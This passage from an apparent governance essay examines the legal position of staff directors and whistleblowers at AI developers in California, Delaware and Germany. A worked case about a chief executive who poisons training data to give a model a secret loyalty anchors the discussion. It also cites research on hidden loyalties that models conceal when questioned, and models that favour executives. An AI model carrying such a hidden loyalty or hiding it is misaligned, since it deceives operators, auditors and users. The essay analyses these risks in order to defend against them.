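California's attorney general is probably the safest person outside the company for the San Francisco researcher to tell. SB 53 would protect her job, and the federal immunity would protect her against a trade-secret claim. An outside director who heard the same remark would have the immunity but no comparable protection against losing their board seat.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how different an employee's position is from a director's. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety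 concerns or speaking out.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies said that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also feared that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

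CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers published their letter on 8 October, about a week after the dismissals, and that OpenAI replied the next morning. Neither side has published the messages at issue, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained anything that METR should not have received. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a document-handling rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

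SB 53 might not protect such communications even if the researchers were covered employees, because METR, an outside evaluator invited by the company, is neither an authority nor one of the internal recipients that the Act lists. This is awkward because safety staff may speak to such evaluators more often than to any regulator.

Suppose the staff director had sent METR the same material:

| | Employee | Director |
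|---|---|---|
| What she may see | What her managers let her see | Nearly everything, with a few exceptions |
| What she must keep secret | What her contract and company policy cover | What her duty of loyalty and the code of conduct cover |
| Who can punish her | Her managers, usually without having to show a reason | Those who elect the board can remove her, and the company can sue |

A staff director's seat would give her some protection, because the chief executive cannot dismiss a director. But she is also an employee, and California employers can generally fire someone without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason is lawful. Managers could accuse her of breaking a document policy as an employee and so avoid arguing about her duties as a director. If only employees could hold the seat, she would lose it along with her job.

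A director also has more confidential information to protect than a researcher does. A researcher may know about one test, while a director also knows how the board reacted, what the lawyers advised and when the company plans to raise money. If she sent METR the test logs it had come to examine, she could say she was helping an inquiry the company had authorised, but if she also sent the board's legal advice, she would be doing roughly what Teno did.

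On the other hand, a staff director can raise concerns directly with the board, something employees can get into trouble for doing. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had written a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's models. Aschenbrenner said human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. This is only his account, and the event predates OpenAI's reorganisation. A director could have put the same memo on the board's agenda without asking anyone's permission.

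### Classified work

The government may classify some of an AI developer's work. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If such work involves classified information, a director can see that information only with a security clearance and a specific need to know, whatever Delaware law provides about access to company records.

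Under the rules for defence contractors, the chair of the board and the most senior manager must normally hold clearances. The board can formally exclude other directors from classified matters instead of having them cleared, so a staff director could be unable to oversee part of the business. Foreign citizens generally cannot get a full clearance, which could rule out many of the researchers whom an AI developer's staff might want to elect. A chief executive could also be tempted to describe a problem as part of the classified work to keep it from her, though she could at least ask the cleared directors to confirm that it was.

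If she did hold a clearance, she would have to sign an agreement with the government that binds her for life. Disclosing classified information to someone not authorised to receive it can be a serious crime, and the board could not release her from these obligations. The trade-secret immunity and SB 53 would give her no defence. She could not describe the problem even to her own lawyer unless the lawyer had the necessary clearance and the government agreed.

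Federal law protects employees of government contractors who report wrongdoing, including substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, to certain recipients, such as an agency's inspector general or members of Congress. Separate rules for intelligence work allow reports to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. These laws protect people as employees, not as directors. A cleared researcher with a board seat should ask the inspector general's office how to submit the information before she writes any of it down, because putting classified details in an ordinary email could be an offence.

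## Writing the rules for a staff director at an AI developer: a worked case

The following case is invented. Larkmoor develops AI models, earns $2 billion a year and has 400 employees. Two of its nine board members are staff directors: an engineer who helps to train the models and a researcher who tests them for dangerous behaviour. After a board meeting, the head of security privately tells the engineer and the chair that access logs show the chief executive had two employees secretly add examples to the training data of Larkmoor's main model. The examples taught the model to favour his instructions over anybody else's and to hide this. Hospitals and banks use the model, and Larkmoor relies on it to write code and watch for intruders. The chair promises to speak to the chief executive and asks the other two not to write anything down.

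*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. The agenda names AI company executives among the possible beneficiaries.

The engineer has only one person's account, and a model can favour a chief executive even if nobody planted that bias. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. The company called this behaviour unintended. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials. The models had to recommend investments that cost a fictional company money at first and paid off later, and they could read that the chief executive's bonus depended on an income target. The results suggest that the models tailored their advice to the bonus.

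Questioning the model would not clear the chief executive either. The research agenda describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger gave Qwen models, a family of open Chinese models, narrow secret loyalties. Auditors never uncovered a loyalty by asking the models directly, even when they knew roughly what to look for. The engineer therefore needs the training data and the record of who changed it. She should not use Larkmoor's model to search them, because it may favour the person she is investigating.

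In the German version, Larkmoor is a stock corporation and the nine people form its supervisory board, so the chief executive is not one of them. The staff would be entitled to three of the nine seats if Larkmoor had more than 500 employees in Germany. It has 400, so they are entitled to none, and we assume that the shareholders have agreed to elect two people chosen by the staff. In the American version, Larkmoor is a Delaware public benefit corporation in San Francisco, and the chief executive sits on the board.

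### What she must keep secret

The engineer mainly needs to tell people what the chief executive did. Revealing how he did it is more dangerous, because anyone who learned the details might be able to pose as him and give orders to a model inside a hospital. Both legal systems would treat those details as secret.

They differ on the tampering itself. In Germany, it is secret only if the company has an objective interest in keeping it secret. Under the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), Larkmoor is a legal person separate from its managers, and it gains nothing from a product that secretly serves one of them. It does have an interest in repairing the model before the news gets out. In *Die Geschäftsordnung des Aufsichtsrats* (2012), a checklist for supervisory board rules, Sick and Köstler write that board members must also consider the common good, which would include the hospitals' patients.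 The engineer can therefore argue that Larkmoor may not hide the tampering from an authority able to stop it, although German lawyers dispute whether even a crime stops being a protected secret.

Under Delaware law, her duty of loyalty and Larkmoor's code of conduct probably require her to keep everything she heard confidential, whether or not the chief executive broke the law. She needs the company's permission or a statutory exception before she tells an outsider.

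### What she can demand alone

The chair's request will not appear in any minutes, because the meeting had ended. The engineer can create a record by writing to every board member except the chief executive. She should state what the head of security reported and that the chair wanted nothing in writing. She should also ask the board to preserve the logs and a copy of the model, and to suspend the chief executive's access to the training systems.

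If the chair does nothing, the German engineer can call a meeting. The American engineer may not be able to, because the company's bylaws may reserve that power for the chair or a group of directors. But she can demand the training records on her own authority as a director, while the German engineer needs a majority to get them unless her ordinary job already gives her access.

The voting rules could also change the outcome. Suppose four members vote to hire an outside investigator, three vote against and two abstain. In the American version, one of those abstaining is the chief executive. The motion passes in Germany because abstentions do not count as votes cast, but it fails in Delaware because it needs a majority of the directors present, which is five out of nine.

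### Whom she may consult

Under both laws, she can speak freely to the other staff director and consult her own lawyer. She should not tell the works council in the German version, or her colleagues on the training team in the American one, even though some of them may already know.

Finding a technical adviser is harder, because few people can search training data for a hidden loyalty and many of them work for Larkmoor's competitors. German law would probably let her consult an independent expert who signs a secrecy agreement. In Delaware, she should first check whether the code of conduct allows it. She could also approach an evaluator whom Larkmoor has already hired, but the dispute over the OpenAI dismissals shows how easily a company can object to the way someone talks to an evaluator. Asking the board to authorise the conversation would be safer, unless the chair's allies control the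 vote.

### Which authority she may tell

In California, the two staff directors have different rights. The state's frontier AI statute limits its special protection to certain safety staff (*California SB 53*, 2025, unofficial copy from AGORA). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. The researcher probably does, and the engineer may not. Other employees can still report breaches of the statute under California's general whistleblower law. The engineer can therefore report a breach, while the researcher can also report a danger that breaks no rule.

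The danger must meet the statute's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and a fall in Larkmoor's share value does not count. The model must also cause the harm in one of the listed ways, which include evading the control of "its frontier developer or user". The chief executive might argue that a model that obeys him is under the developer's control, but the developer is Larkmoor, not him, and the hospital using the model has lost control of it too. The researcher would still need a plausible account of how more than 50 people could be killed or seriously injured.

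A breach may be easier to show. A company of Larkmoor's size must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If Larkmoor promises in its framework that two people will review every change to the training data, the chief executive has probably caused a breach. If it promises only "appropriate controls", the engineer has much less to report, so she should read the public framework before she writes to anybody.

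Larkmoor may also have misled the public about its safety practices, but the statute excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The employees who wrote the framework may have known nothing about the tampering. If so, a court would have to decide whether to attribute the chief executive's knowledge to the company.

The state's attorney general is the right recipient for either report. The office can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the reports are exempt from public-records law. The office may share them with other parts of government, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity.

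In the German version, the engineer could write to the external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice if she had reasonable grounds to suspect a covered breach, such as criminal breach of trust if the chief executive had abused his position and damaged the company's assets. She could also report a breach of the EU's AI Act to the AI Office. She would not have to predict 50 casualties to use either route, but the law would not protect her for reporting a change that was merely alarming.

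### What she risks

Because the German engineer's seat is voluntary, the shareholders can normally remove her with three quarters of the votes cast, without giving a reason. They cannot remove a worker director elected under the co-determination statutes this way. In Delaware, stockholders can usually remove a director by simple majority.

Her job is better protected in Germany, where the presumption of reprisal puts the burden of proof on the company. In California, she would have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. Larkmoor would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other safety staff from speaking up.

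If either engineer tells the wrong person, these protections may not apply, and Larkmoor could sue her. She also takes a risk if she obeys the chair, because customers will keep using the model while she waits for him to speak privately with the chief executive.

### Rules that could close the gaps

Published proposals for AI companies mostly concern employees and auditors. Several of the rules below adapt them for directors. Rules without a named source are new suggestions, and their legal form is untested.

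| Rule | Germany | Delaware and California |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable matters, including lawful dangers | Board guidelines can explain existing law; legislation must add new exceptions | Charter, bylaws or a contract with the director; legislation for protection against reprisals |
| Named outside recipients | Contracts with the recipients for confidential advice; legislation for a wider right to report | Contracts with the recipients and a matching exception in the code of conduct |
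| Independent counsel | Board resolution and a contract with the law firm | Bylaws or contract |
| Minuted objection and escalation | Statute for the minutes; board rules for escalation inside the board | Bylaws |
| Reasons for resigning | Board rules for a letter to members; legislation to reveal secrets | Contract; securities rules at listed companies |
| Protection of the seat | Articles for voluntary seats; statute for compulsory ones | Charter |
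| Protection of the job | Employment contract in part; legislation for the rest | Employment contract or legislation |

In Germany, statute overrides the company's articles, which override the board's own rules. Sick and Köstler add that a majority can change the board's rules at any time, so a hostile majority could repeal a helpful one. Because all board members have the same rights and duties, a German company would have to offer these rights to every member. This might make them easier to pass, since a shareholder member could also come across a secret like Larkmoor's.

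**A list of reportable matters.** A director should be able to tell a named recipient if she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- Somebody has changed a model so that it secretly favours a person or group.
- One person can change, copy or release a model without anyone else's approval.
- Somebody has falsified a safety result or withheld it from the board.
- The company's activities pose a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if they are legal.

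The test in the last item comes from Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has used this test for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before somebody may speak up. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

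OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) shows that a company can protect people who report lawful dangers without waiting for Congress. It covers good-faith concerns about harm from the company's AI, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. People may go to an outside authority without notifying OpenAI. The policy suggests taking reports of breached fiduciary duties, the duties that directors and officers owe their company, to California's attorney general. However, the outside recipients are all public bodies, and the policy was written mainly for staff, though its appendix for the European Union mentions board members.

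Such a policy may also be hard to enforce. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they expressly say so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. A Delaware company should therefore put the list in a contract with its staff director, which a new board cannot rewrite on its own.

German companies have less freedom. Under the Bayer judgment, neither the articles nor the board's rules can loosen the duty of secrecy. A company can consent to the disclosure of particular information, and its lawyers might argue that the list gives this consent in advance. But a standing permission for a whole class of secrets looks much like a looser rule, so only legislation would make it safe. Parliament could extend the Whistleblower Protection Act to serious dangers that break no law, and state that the Act covers board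 members.

Directors should normally raise a listed matter with the board before they tell a recipient. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's collection of AI companies' answers about their safety practices, contains a useful list of exceptions to adapt. Companies were asked whether they protect external disclosure when harm is imminent, management or the board is implicated, the person reasonably fears retaliation, or an internal investigation misses its deadline. Larkmoor's engineer could rely on the second exception at once, because the chief executive is the suspect and the chair wants no record.

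According to *Call on AI companies*, current and former AI employees asked in 2024 for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization". A company could name three or four outside recipients for such concerns in advance, so that a frightened director would not have to choose one alone.

Those on the list should not all depend on the same government. According to Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest*, every institution now positioned to evaluate frontier models belongs to the US executive branch, which has no incentive to look for hidden objectives that favour it. Adding a state attorney general and a private auditor would make the list more independent. Larkmoor may soon have an auditor anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December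 to hire external safety auditors.

Delaware case law shows why the recipient needs a written right to the information. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) contrasts the Icahn ruling with an earlier case about the company FairXchange, in which the Court of Chancery treated a fund with its own board designee as inside the company's "circle of confidentiality", even for legal advice. A contract could expressly place the auditor inside that circle. It should also specify whom the auditor may tell, because, as the law firm Morris James notes, a right to receive secrets does not include a right to spread them. The contract might let Larkmoor's auditor alert the attorney general and affected hospitals, but not the press.

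In Germany, the same contract would work best for confidential advice, which a board member may already take if she prevents leaks. Letting an auditor alert others on her behalf would need legislation, because that goes well beyond an adviser's role.

**Independent counsel.** Larkmoor's lawyers work for the company and normally take instructions from its managers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier OpenAI policy for sending reports through the legal team that would have to defend the company.

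The company should pay for a staff director's lawyer but not choose the lawyer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Miles Brundage, of the AI auditing institute AVERI, suggesting the same principle for safety audits, that "auditees can pay but not select". Larkmoor could pay a fixed annual sum to a law firm that the staff directors choose, under a contract that the company's managers cannot cancel during a dispute. The bills should not reveal what the director asked. Because the sum is fixed, they also would not alert the chief executive when a director suddenly consults a whistleblowing specialist.

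German board members can already have an objection recorded in the minutes, but the chair signs them. A board rule could let any member file an objection in her own words, including a request to keep something off the record. The company secretary, who manages the board's papers, would send it to every uninvolved member within two days.

If the board had not decided what to do within 14 days, the director could take the objection to a named recipient. OpenAI aims to give people who report misconduct an update within 30 days, but a model with a secret loyalty could do considerable damage in that time. In Delaware, the bylaws could provide for this whole procedure. A German board rule could require the circulation and the deadline, but it could not by itself authorise the director to go to the named recipient.

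A director who resigns may tell the board why, but she generally cannot make its secrets public. Sick and Köstler report that German board rules often require a month's notice unless there is serious cause. A rule could let her leave at once after objecting about a listed matter, and require the company to give her resignation letter to all board members and her successor.

US securities rules already go further for listed companies. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must publish the circumstances and any letter she wrote about them. An unlisted developer could promise something similar by contract, leaving out confidential information. But even "I resigned over an unresolved safety matter" is a strong hint when it comes from a director. At a listed company, that statement should go out in an official announcement,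 not in a message to friends.

A Delaware charter could protect the staff's seats by creating a special class of shares, held on behalf of the staff, whose only right is to elect two directors. Under Delaware law, only that class could remove those directors without cause. The other stockholders would also need the class's consent to amend the charter to abolish its special rights, which protects the seats better than the agreement in the Footprint case did. A German company's articles can raise the majority needed to remove board members elected by the shareholders, though the equal-treatment principle probably means raising it for all of them.

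A staff director's job needs its own protection. Her contract could allow Larkmoor to dismiss her only for serious cause during her term and for two years afterwards. It should also protect her shares. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In Germany, a contract can exclude ordinary dismissal but not dismissal for serious cause, so only legislation could require an outside body to approve the latter first. Works councillors already have this protection. The simplest way for California to help would be to extend SB 53 to all employees and board members.

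### The case against wide exceptions

Leaks are the most serious concern at an AI developer. Someone might use a right to disclose dangers as cover for taking a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or revealing an unrepaired security flaw. The rules should therefore let a director describe a problem but forbid taking weights, working attack code or the details of an unrepaired flaw out of the company. A recipient of a disclosure who needs to see this material should inspect it on the company's premises, with independently supplied tools.

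If the engineer fears that somebody will alter the logs first, she could give her lawyer a cryptographic hash of them, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if anybody edits the file but doesn't reveal its contents. The hash would show that someone had altered the logs, but could not restore them. Inspection also carries a risk, because a person who finds the trigger for a secret loyalty can remember it, and foreign spies would have one more target. Having few recipients reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

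Another objection is that people will be less candid in a boardroom if any member can report what they say. The list limits this problem by covering acts and dangers, not opinions or votes. A director's argument for releasing a risky model should stay confidential, but a chair's request that others hide a listed matter should not. Some executives will still speak more cautiously, and a security chief with a vague early worry may wait for proof before telling the board. This is a real drawback, because such worries are often what a board most needs to hear.

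Leaders might also move sensitive decisions out of the boardroom. Larkmoor's chair tried this even without a wide exception to avoid, and such an exception would give other leaders another reason to try. German boards can partly prevent it by listing transactions that need their consent. A company could add to that list any change to whose instructions a model favours, and a Delaware board could limit its executives' authority in the same way. The research agenda on secret loyalties recommends "zero-trust governance" of access to training systems, including for executives. In practice, the system could block any change that a second, independent person had not approved. No disclosure clause can stop directors from settling their votes in private, and the chief executive could still agree on a plan with the chair over dinner, but he would need more help to carry it out.

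Companies may also fear that staff directors will use safety reports as leverage in labour disputes. Suppose Larkmoor's employees are negotiating over pay, and the engineer offers to stay silent about the model in return for a better deal. The rules should deny protection to anyone who tries to bargain with a report. They should also exclude pay and ordinary working conditions from the matters directors may report, and unions from the permitted recipients.

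A director who makes no such offer could still file an accurate report just before a strike vote, knowing it would embarrass management, and the company would have to accept this. If protection depended on her timing or motives, management could contest almost any report made during a pay dispute, while the hospitals kept using a model that secretly favoured the company's chief executive.
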